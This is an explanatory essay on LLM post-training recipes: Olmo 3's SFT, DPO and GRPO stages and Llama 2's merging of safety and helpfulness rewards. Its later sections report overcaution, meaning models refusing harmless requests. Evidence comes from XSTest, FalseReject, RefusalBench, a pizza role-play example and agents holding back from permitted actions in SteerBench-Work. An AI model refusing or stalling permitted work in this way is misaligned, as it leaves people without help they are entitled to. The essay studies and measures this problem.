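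The difference between SFT and DPO helps explain the result. SFT trains a model to imitate the text it is given, while DPO uses the text mainly to teach the model what makes one response better than another. As a rough analogy, a student whose essays deserve 7 out of 10 will get worse by copying essays that deserve 6, but can improve beyond 7 by comparing a 6 with a 3 and learning what makes the 6 better.

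The analogy doesn't fully explain Olmo 3, because Qwen-3-32B isn't a weak teacher. Perhaps the SFT model had already learned what it could from similar teachers. Wolfe reports the result and the intuition about differences but doesn't settle why the extra SFT did harm. The result complicates an earlier recommendation from Rafailov and colleagues, repeated in Wolfe's DPO post, that developers who use preference data from other models should first run SFT on the chosen responses. That step would probably have hurt Olmo 3.

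The same principle explains a failure during the development of Olmo 3 Instruct. For Tulu 3 and Olmo 2, AI2 had gathered responses from a pool of models, asked GPT-4o to score them and built preference pairs from the scores. It then updated this pipeline with newer models and GPT-4.1 as the judge, but the new data brought no gains and even performed worse than the Olmo 2 dataset.

Wolfe explains that every model in the updated pool was good, so the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed. AI2 fixed this by including at least one much worse model in the pool and always pairing the best response with the worst. Meta had faced the same problem as near-ties became more common in its human comparisons, but its researchers kept collecting comparisons between good responses.

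AI2 builds each Olmo 3 Think preference pair from two Qwen responses and assumes that the larger model's is better, so no annotator has to choose. The assumption is usually correct, but the two models differ in many ways besides quality, and Olmo can learn any of those differences through DPO. For Olmo 3 Instruct, AI2 limited one of them, length, because LLM judges tend to favor longer responses. It kept only chat pairs whose responses were within 100 tokens of each other in length. Some benchmark scores fell, but researchers who read the output preferred it, and the resulting model was a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

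### Reinforcement learning with checkers and a judge

The last stage of Olmo 3 Think's training uses about 100,000 prompts in math, code, instruction following and general chat. A program compares math answers with the known solution, test cases check code, and small functions check whether responses followed verifiable instructions. For chat, AI2 used Qwen-3-32B as a judge, so the recipe goes beyond strict RLVR, and the chat rewards again depend on a model that can make mistakes.

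The algorithm is GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares them. Suppose three of eight answers to a math problem are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0, so the average is 0.375. Each right answer is 0.625 above the average and becomes more likely, and each wrong one is 0.375 below it and becomes less likely. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. AI2 discarded such groups during training. For Think, it had already removed prompts that the DPO model solved more than 62.5% of the time.

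AI2 also dropped the KL penalty, which had been central to RLHF in 2023. Wolfe notes that this is common for reasoning models, because keeping a model close to its starting point may be too restrictive when the developer wants it to change a lot. A reward from a program is also harder to exploit than one from a reward model, so the penalty is less necessary. Online training also seems to limit drift on its own. Wolfe reports that models trained this way drift relatively little from where they began and lose fewer old skills than models trained with SFT, apparently because they learn from text they were already likely to generate.

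Most of the computing power went into generating responses. For the 32B model, AI2 used 20 servers to generate text and eight to train on it, and the training servers still spent about 75% of their time waiting. Better scheduling cut the training time from over 15 days to about six. AI2 later continued the run for another three weeks and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. Wolfe reports that the model kept improving through the end of the run.

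The DPO stage was still useful because reinforcement learning gave better results when it started from the DPO model than from the SFT model. AI2 thus combined both approaches from the online-offline debate, using DPO to prepare the model for online training.

Olmo 3 also provides some evidence on whether reinforcement learning can extend the limits of what a model can do, as Meta's researchers had said of RLHF. Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that a base model can match its RLVR-trained version given enough attempts at each problem. On this view, RLVR makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. In Olmo 3 RL-Zero, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose slightly. Wolfe takes this as a sign that the model learned to solve some problems it previously could not, though 32 attempts may be too few to find everything the base model can do.

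Wolfe's 2026 posts take up problems that this stage leaves open. One is how to reward writing or research, which no program can check. Wolfe describes rubrics as a promising approach, in which an LLM judge grades a response against a checklist written for that prompt. Another is how to train agents on long tasks, where an agent may take dozens of steps but receive a single reward at the end that shows only whether the whole attempt succeeded. In *Agentic World Models*, Wolfe proposes easing this problem by teaching agents to model their environment.

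### A stricter standard of openness

Wolfe had praised the Llama 2 paper for its transparency. By December 2025, Wolfe described published weights, even with a technical report, as "only a shallow snapshot of the model's training process". The two judgments are compatible, but Wolfe now expects developers to release intermediate versions of the model along with its data and code, and Llama 2 falls well short of that.

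The dispute over random rewards gave Wolfe a concrete reason to care. Random rewards had originally produced clear gains only in Qwen 2.5 models on a single math benchmark, which suggested that something specific to Qwen might be the cause. AI2's test on Olmo 3 couldn't distinguish between contamination and Wolfe's other candidate explanation, the cap on updates. If the cap limits any rise in a token's probability to 20% of its current value per round, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, while one at 1% can reach only 1.2%, so the probabilities of outputs the model already favors can increase more.

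Olmo 3 Think trails Qwen 3, particularly at 7B, and Wolfe suggests that AI2's decision to disclose its training data may be part of the reason. AI2 had to leave out some data sources to keep a license that permits commercial use, while developers who don't reveal their data don't face that constraint. Wolfe presents no test that separates the effect of disclosure from differences in budget or method.

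Even Olmo 3 isn't completely open, because much of its post-training data came from Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI models, whose developers haven't published their own training data. An outsider who finds odd behavior in Olmo 3 can search for the training examples that caused it, but can't find out why Qwen-3-32B generated them that way.

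## Helpfulness against safety in the recipes, 2023 to 2026

A post-training recipe must also determine how the model handles requests it perhaps should decline. In the 2023 piece on Llama 2, Wolfe argued that alignment criteria are "oftentimes a tradeoff". Wolfe's example was that refusing an unsafe question makes a model safer but "(arguably)" less helpful. An annotator's choice between the refusal and a full answer depends on whether they are judging safety or helpfulness. A reward model trained on such choices learns a blend of the two judgments and can't separate them.

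### Two judgments, two reward models

In a footnote, Wolfe suggests that judging one criterion at a time, as Meta's annotators did, is less mentally demanding and so probably improves the labels. For the safety comparisons, annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke an unsafe response. Meta's instructions combined a risk category (crime, hateful or harmful behavior, or unqualified advice on subjects like medicine) with a style of attack, such as a false premise, a metaphor or role-play. The annotators then chose the safer of two responses and recorded whether each was safe.

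Both responses were safe in 47% of these pairs and both were unsafe in 35%. In the other 18%, only the chosen response was safe. Meta included no pairs in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one, so the safety data had no examples of helpfulness outweighing safety. Its researchers believed that people would prefer the safer response anyway.

Wolfe writes that Touvron and colleagues at Meta found separate reward models to be the best way to capture human preferences, but their evidence is weaker than that suggests. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed with annotators 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On safety comparisons, the safety model led by only 64.5% to 62.8%. The researchers report no single model trained for both goals, and say only that the tension between the goals "may confuse" one. The two models also weren't fully separate,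 because the helpfulness model's training data included some safety comparisons, which may be why it scored almost as high as the safety model on safety.

### How Meta merged the scores

Separate reward models only postpone the conflict, because PPO needs one reward for each response. Wolfe's explainer leaves out how Meta got from two scores to one. Touvron and colleagues give this rule:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is tagged, or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

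Here *R<sub>s</sub>* is the safety score and *R<sub>h</sub>* is the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. A tagged prompt is one Meta had marked in advance as likely to lead to an unsafe response.

Meta published both scores for a few sample responses. The table shows the rule's result for three of them, with and without a tag on the prompt.

| Request and response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward if tagged | Reward if untagged |
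|---|---|---|---|---|
| How a Ponzi scheme works: full explanation | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| How to cheat car buyers: refusal | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Jokes for a comedy roast: an insulting joke | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The Ponzi explanation's safety score is above the 0.15 threshold, so its reward depends on whether Meta tagged the prompt. The same is true of the refusal to help cheat car buyers, which earns a high reward only with the tag. The roast joke's safety score is below the threshold, so the joke gets that score with or without the tag. Meta converted each result to a logit, which spreads out scores near 0 and 1, and then normalized it before using it. The Ponzi explanation's logit is about 3.9 without the tag and −1.3 with it.

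The rule scores each response on either safety or helpfulness, and never weighs one against the other. On a tagged prompt it uses only the safety score, so a curt refusal beats a useful answer that scores slightly lower on safety. On an untagged prompt, it uses only the helpfulness score once the response's safety score is above 0.15. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below that threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe ones. Meta therefore relied heavily on having tagged the right prompts.

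### Meta's test of the trade-off

Meta trained six versions of Llama 2 to test whether safety training made the model less helpful. Each got the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. Touvron and colleagues present this as a test of the RLHF stage, but they trained the versions with the SFT procedure. The results therefore reflect the data mix and are little evidence about the merging rule.

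As the safety data increased, the average safety score on adversarial prompts rose sharply and the worst responses gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score on ordinary prompts stayed about the same. Meta's researchers suggested that they already had enough helpfulness data to keep that score from falling.

An average can hide individual failures, though. One test prompt told the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza, who thinks pineapple on it is "an abomination", and then invited her out for a slice. The model trained with half the safety data accepted. The one trained with all of it declined and objected to the word "abomination". This was a false refusal, yet the safety reward model gave it 0.70, against 0.44 for the acceptance. Its helpfulness score was only 0.04, against 0.81 for the acceptance.

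Meta then used a classifier to count false refusals. These rose from one to eight (0.006% to 0.05%) on the ordinary helpfulness prompts, far too few to change an average. Meta also wrote 210 borderline prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe, which is a kind of candy. The false refusal rate on these prompts rose from 15% to 27%. The trade-off was therefore real, but it mostly affected borderline prompts, which were rare in the main test.

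Context distillation, another of Meta's safety methods, also caused false refusals. Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before an adversarial prompt, collected the model's response, and trained the model to give that response without the instruction. When Meta tried this on harmless prompts, the answers got worse and the model refused more often. So Meta limited the method to adversarial prompts and kept a new response only if the safety reward model scored it above the original. That filter could still let through a vague answer, since the safety reward model had rewarded needless caution elsewhere.

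### False refusals after Llama 2

Researchers soon quantified the complaints about refusals that Wolfe mentioned in a footnote. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that sound unsafe, such as how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. They labeled every response by hand.

| Model (2023) | Safe questions fully refused | Unsafe questions fully refused |
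|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B chat, original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 70B chat, no system prompt | 14% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, no system prompt | 0.8% | 23.5% |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 treated a question about where to buy a can of Coke as a request for illegal drugs. Meta dropped the prompt after an early version of this study and other criticism. Without the prompt, the model refused far fewer safe questions and still didn't fully answer any of the unsafe ones.

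The Mistral rows fit Wolfe's idea of a trade-off, since adding a safety prompt raised both kinds of refusal. But a trade-off doesn't fully explain the difference between Llama 2 and GPT-4. GPT-4 refused as many unsafe questions as Llama 2 did without the system prompt, but fewer than half as many safe ones. Many of Llama 2's false refusals therefore added no safety, at least on this test. Röttger and colleagues suspected that words like "killing" had appeared mostly in unsafe contexts in the safety training data, and that the model had learned to react to the words themselves. They couldn't check because Meta hadn't published the data.

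*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports lower rates for current models, which refuse only 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest's safe questions. The comparison with the earlier figures is rough because the two studies score refusals differently. The same models refused 15.2% to 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer and harder set of harmless requests. Developers have mostly fixed the obvious mistakes, but models still often refuse harmless prompts that look more suspicious.

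Some refusals no longer come from the model. On another hard set of harmless prompts, the provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model refused a further 6.2%. Changing the post-training recipe would affect only the model's own refusals.

Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. A common shortcut is to search for stock phrases like "I'm sorry", which in 2023 misclassified a GPT-4 reply that began with condolences for a dead hamster. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from judges, because the model often opens with an apology and then answers. It underestimated Opus 5's rate, at 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%, because that model refuses more conversationally.

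Models now differ widely in how often they refuse requests in specialist areas. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave models identical biology research prompts and found refusal rates from 0.6% to 94.9%. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had one of the three lowest rates, but a very low rate isn't necessarily good, because some of the prompts had possible harmful uses. At the high end, three models refused more than half of the prompts written to be legitimate research requests.

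The imbalance also appears in agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), models had to decide whether to proceed with an action or hold back. They held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, and went ahead in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. A developer might accept that ratio if a wrong action does much more damage than a delay.

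### Harm as a cost

In *The Story of RLHF*, Wolfe describes Safe RLHF as a way to balance conflicting criteria through rewards and costs. Its developers, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a reward model on helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on harmlessness comparisons. The cost model also learned from labels that marked each response as safe or unsafe, so its score is meant to be above zero for harmful responses and below zero for harmless ones. Training then aims for

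$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

where *r* is the reward, *c* the cost, and *d* a setting that makes the limit stricter or looser. In practice the model learns to maximize *r* − λ*c*. The weight λ rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls once it is under.

Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, while a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. With λ at 0.5, the harmful answer scores 1.5 and the refusal 0.5, so training favors the harmful answer. If the model then gives too many harmful answers, λ rises. With λ at 3, the harmful answer scores −1 and the refusal 3. Once the model is safe enough, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more, which should discourage needless refusals.

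Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable weight with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high fixed weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even moderate ones did worse than the adjustable weight, with GPT-4 as the judge. They group Llama 2 with the methods that need hand-set weights, but Meta's rule is a switch with a hand-set threshold, which their experiment didn't test.

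Agreement rates between annotators also provide some evidence for Wolfe's footnote about annotators. When annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. When they gave one overall preference, agreement fell to 61.7%.

Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses from Alpaca-7B fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, while human ratings of its helpfulness rose considerably. Alpaca-7B was an early model that had no RLHF before this training and was weak at both goals. A model that starts out this way can evidently improve on both at once. The evaluation prompts also leaned toward unsafe topics, so they reveal little about false refusals on everyday requests.

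Another weakness is that the limit applies to the average cost, so very safe responses can offset a few harmful ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several successors. One replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee, and another, SafeDPO, doesn't use reinforcement learning. The paper's own method balances reward against cost as the model generates text, without changing the model's weights.

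All these methods take the harmlessness labels as given, so a better rule for merging scores can't correct a mistaken idea of harm in the labels. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Khaoula Chehbouni and colleagues audited Anthropic's widely used helpful-and-harmless dataset. They found quality problems and a poorly developed concept of harm, and showed that training on the data could make a model's safety behavior differ between demographic groups. Meta had used the harmlessness half of that dataset, about 44,000 comparisons, in training its safety reward model.

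### Safety in Tulu 3 and Olmo 3

For Tulu 3, AI2 ran its own version of Meta's test. When its researchers removed the safety data from the SFT mix, safety scores fell but most other skills stayed about the same, so they described the safety data as largely "orthogonal" to the rest. They also found that adding harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones helped prevent false refusals, which fits Röttger and colleagues' explanation. Like Meta's average helpfulness score, tests of math or general knowledge would miss most false refusals, because few of their questions sound dangerous. The result shows that safety data needn't make a model worse at math, but it doesn't rule out other losses in helpfulness.

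By December 2025, Wolfe barely discussed the conflict between helpfulness and safety when writing about recipes. Wolfe lists safety as one subject of Olmo 3 Think's SFT data, alongside math, science, coding, instruction following and chat, but it isn't among the four domains of the reinforcement learning stage. AI2's own report, *Olmo 3* (2025), has the same emphasis. Its main sections cover the base model and the three post-trained versions, whereas Meta's Llama 2 paper had a main section on safety.

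The trade-offs that Wolfe does discuss are mostly between skills, apart from the one between brevity and benchmark scores in Olmo 3 Instruct. In midtraining, a late phase of pretraining on selected data, a larger share of math and code improved those skills but weakened others. When AI2 trained Olmo 3 RL-Zero on several domains at once, the model improved in each but lagged behind versions trained on one domain alone. For Olmo 3 Think, mixing domains lowered the reward during training but improved results on other tests, apparently because the model was less able to over-optimize for any one domain.

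Like Meta, AI2 had to train one model to meet several goals. It chose a similar solution, in which the type of prompt determines which checker or judge provides the reward. But Wolfe describes no counterpart to Meta's 0.15 threshold, which let a bad safety score override everything else. An unsafe chat response would lose reward only if the Qwen judge marked it down.

Olmo 3 Think therefore seems to get most of its refusal behavior before reinforcement learning, which could then weaken it. Wolfe observes that online training preserves old skills relatively well, which suggests the damage would be small. Because AI2 released the model at each stage, outsiders can run XSTest and FalseReject on the SFT, DPO and final versions to see where refusals of harmful and harmless requests change.
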